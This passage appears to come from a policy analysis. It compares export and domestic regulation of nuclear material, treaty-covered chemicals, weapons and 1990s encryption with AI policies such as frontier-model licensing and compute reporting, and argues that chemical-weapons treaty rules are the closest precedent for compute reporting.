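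| Technology | Rules on exports | Rules at home | Closest AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material and reactors | Licence | Licence, accounting and inspection | Licensing of frontier models |
| Industrial chemicals covered by the treaty | Limits on some buyers | Declarations above a threshold, with inspections | Compute reporting |
| Weapons | Licence | Annual registration of manufacturers | A register of large developers |
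| Encryption in the 1990s | Licence for strong products | None | Chip controls alone |

The chemical rules are the best precedent for compute reporting. They cover private companies doing mostly harmless work, they apply from a published threshold, and they are run by the same agency Biden chose to handle compute reporting. Congress also wrote a law specifically to authorize them, whereas Biden's reporting requirement had no such law. Nuclear regulation is the precedent for licensing, but one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power for twenty years after 1954, until Congress separated the two roles.
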